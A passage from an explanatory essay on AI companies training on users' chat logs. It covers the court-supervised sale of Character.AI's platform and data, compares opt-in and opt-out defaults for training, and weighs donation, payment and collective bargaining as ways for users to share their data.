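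Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and of any chats users wrote as minors. The judge had at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale of personal data. The court later ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

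On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) presents the transfer as a way for users to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and denies that the buyer is a data broker. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

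Excluding those accounts is a real concession, and the states' pressure probably helped secure it. But it doesn't cover minors who claimed to be adults, and it may not cover people who have turned 18 since writing their chats. The sale also includes Character.AI's models, so the buyer would get whatever those models learned from teenagers even without the teenagers' records. The buyer says it is committed to the existing privacy standards. Users would be safer with a court order that holds the buyer to those standards, limits training on old chats and gives everyone time to delete their data before the transfer.

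### The case for opting out and the case against

Developers' best argument for the opt-out default is that an opt-in rule would leave them with much less data from a much less typical group of people. Users who look for a setting to switch on would probably be unusually keen on AI. Microsoft makes a version of this argument when it tells users in its privacy materials that more diverse conversations help its models serve different languages, regions and cultures. It may also be fair to expect users who benefit from other people's corrections to contribute some of their own.

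In a hypothetical product with 100 million users, 20 million are happy to share their chats for training, 30 million object and 50 million don't mind. Only one in ten of those who dislike the default setting change it, and everyone else leaves it alone. Sharing by default would therefore include 27 million users who object, while requiring users to opt in would leave out 18 million who are happy to share.

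| | Training on by default | Training off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose chats the company can use | 97 million | 2 million |
| Objectors whose chats it uses anyway | 27 million | 0 |
| Willing users it leaves out | 0 | 18 million |

Training on the chats of a user who objects is a more serious mistake than leaving out a user who is willing. The objector can't take the chats back once a model has been trained on them, while the willing user loses almost nothing and can turn training on later.

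Critics can also question how much data a company needs. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with tens of thousands of prompts, and it forecast a new model's behaviour from 1.3 million conversations. Two million willing users could supply far more than that, although their data would cover rare languages and unusual tasks less well. An opt-out rule produces a skewed sample too, since people who handle confidential work may be more likely to opt out.

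Another reply is that developers evidently manage without much of the valuable professional data from their business customers. King and colleagues point out that companies generally exclude this data by default, so privacy is standard for organisations but something individuals have to request. Anthropic also built leading models while it still asked consumers to opt in. Its decision to change suggests that it expected the additional data to be useful, but not that it needed it.

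Companies could avoid both defaults by asking everyone to choose, with neither answer selected in advance and buttons of the same size. Anthropic's pop-up came close to this. Asking this way would also reach the willing users whom an opt-in rule misses, so developers who believe that people are happy to help have little reason to fear it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't state in their terms how many users switch training off, so it is hard for outsiders to estimate how much training data the change would lose.

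### Donation, payment and bargaining

Some people would give their data if someone asked at the right moment, as WildChat's users did in return for free access to a chatbot. A company could offer a similar choice for single conversations by showing users exactly what it would receive and letting them remove parts before sending.

Users consent most clearly when they choose which chats to donate, but they are likely to leave out embarrassing failures and private subjects, where a model may most need to improve. Donated chats would therefore work better alongside paid testing than as a company's only source of training data.

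Paying users for their data would recognise its value, but each person's share would be small. If a company with 500 million users set aside $500 million a year, each user would get a dollar a year. Even the winning bid for Character.AI's whole platform, including its brand and models, comes to less than $2 per adult US account, although bankruptcy sales tend to be cheap. Larger payments make sense for scarce skills or for work done on request, such as filming household chores.

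Paying for ordinary chats would also encourage people to produce worthless ones, or to sell secrets that belong to their employer or their family. If the payment were a discount, people with less money would be under more pressure to give up their privacy.

Users could achieve more by bargaining as a group, because one user's refusal has almost no effect on a company, while the refusal of a million might affect its next model. An organisation acting for users could negotiate over money, how long the company keeps chats, who reads them and what happens to them if it goes bankrupt. Large business customers already get such terms in their contracts.

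It is hard to decide who should speak for hundreds of millions of people who have never met and want different things. Some would trade privacy for a better product and others would not, so a collective agreement should still let individuals refuse. People mentioned in other users' chats would have no vote. Bargaining is more realistic at work, where the group is easy to define and may already have a union. Meta's employees and the Indian factory workers who wear body cameras have more bargaining power than ChatGPT's users, because an employer can't easily replace the recordings if the whole workforce refuses to make them.
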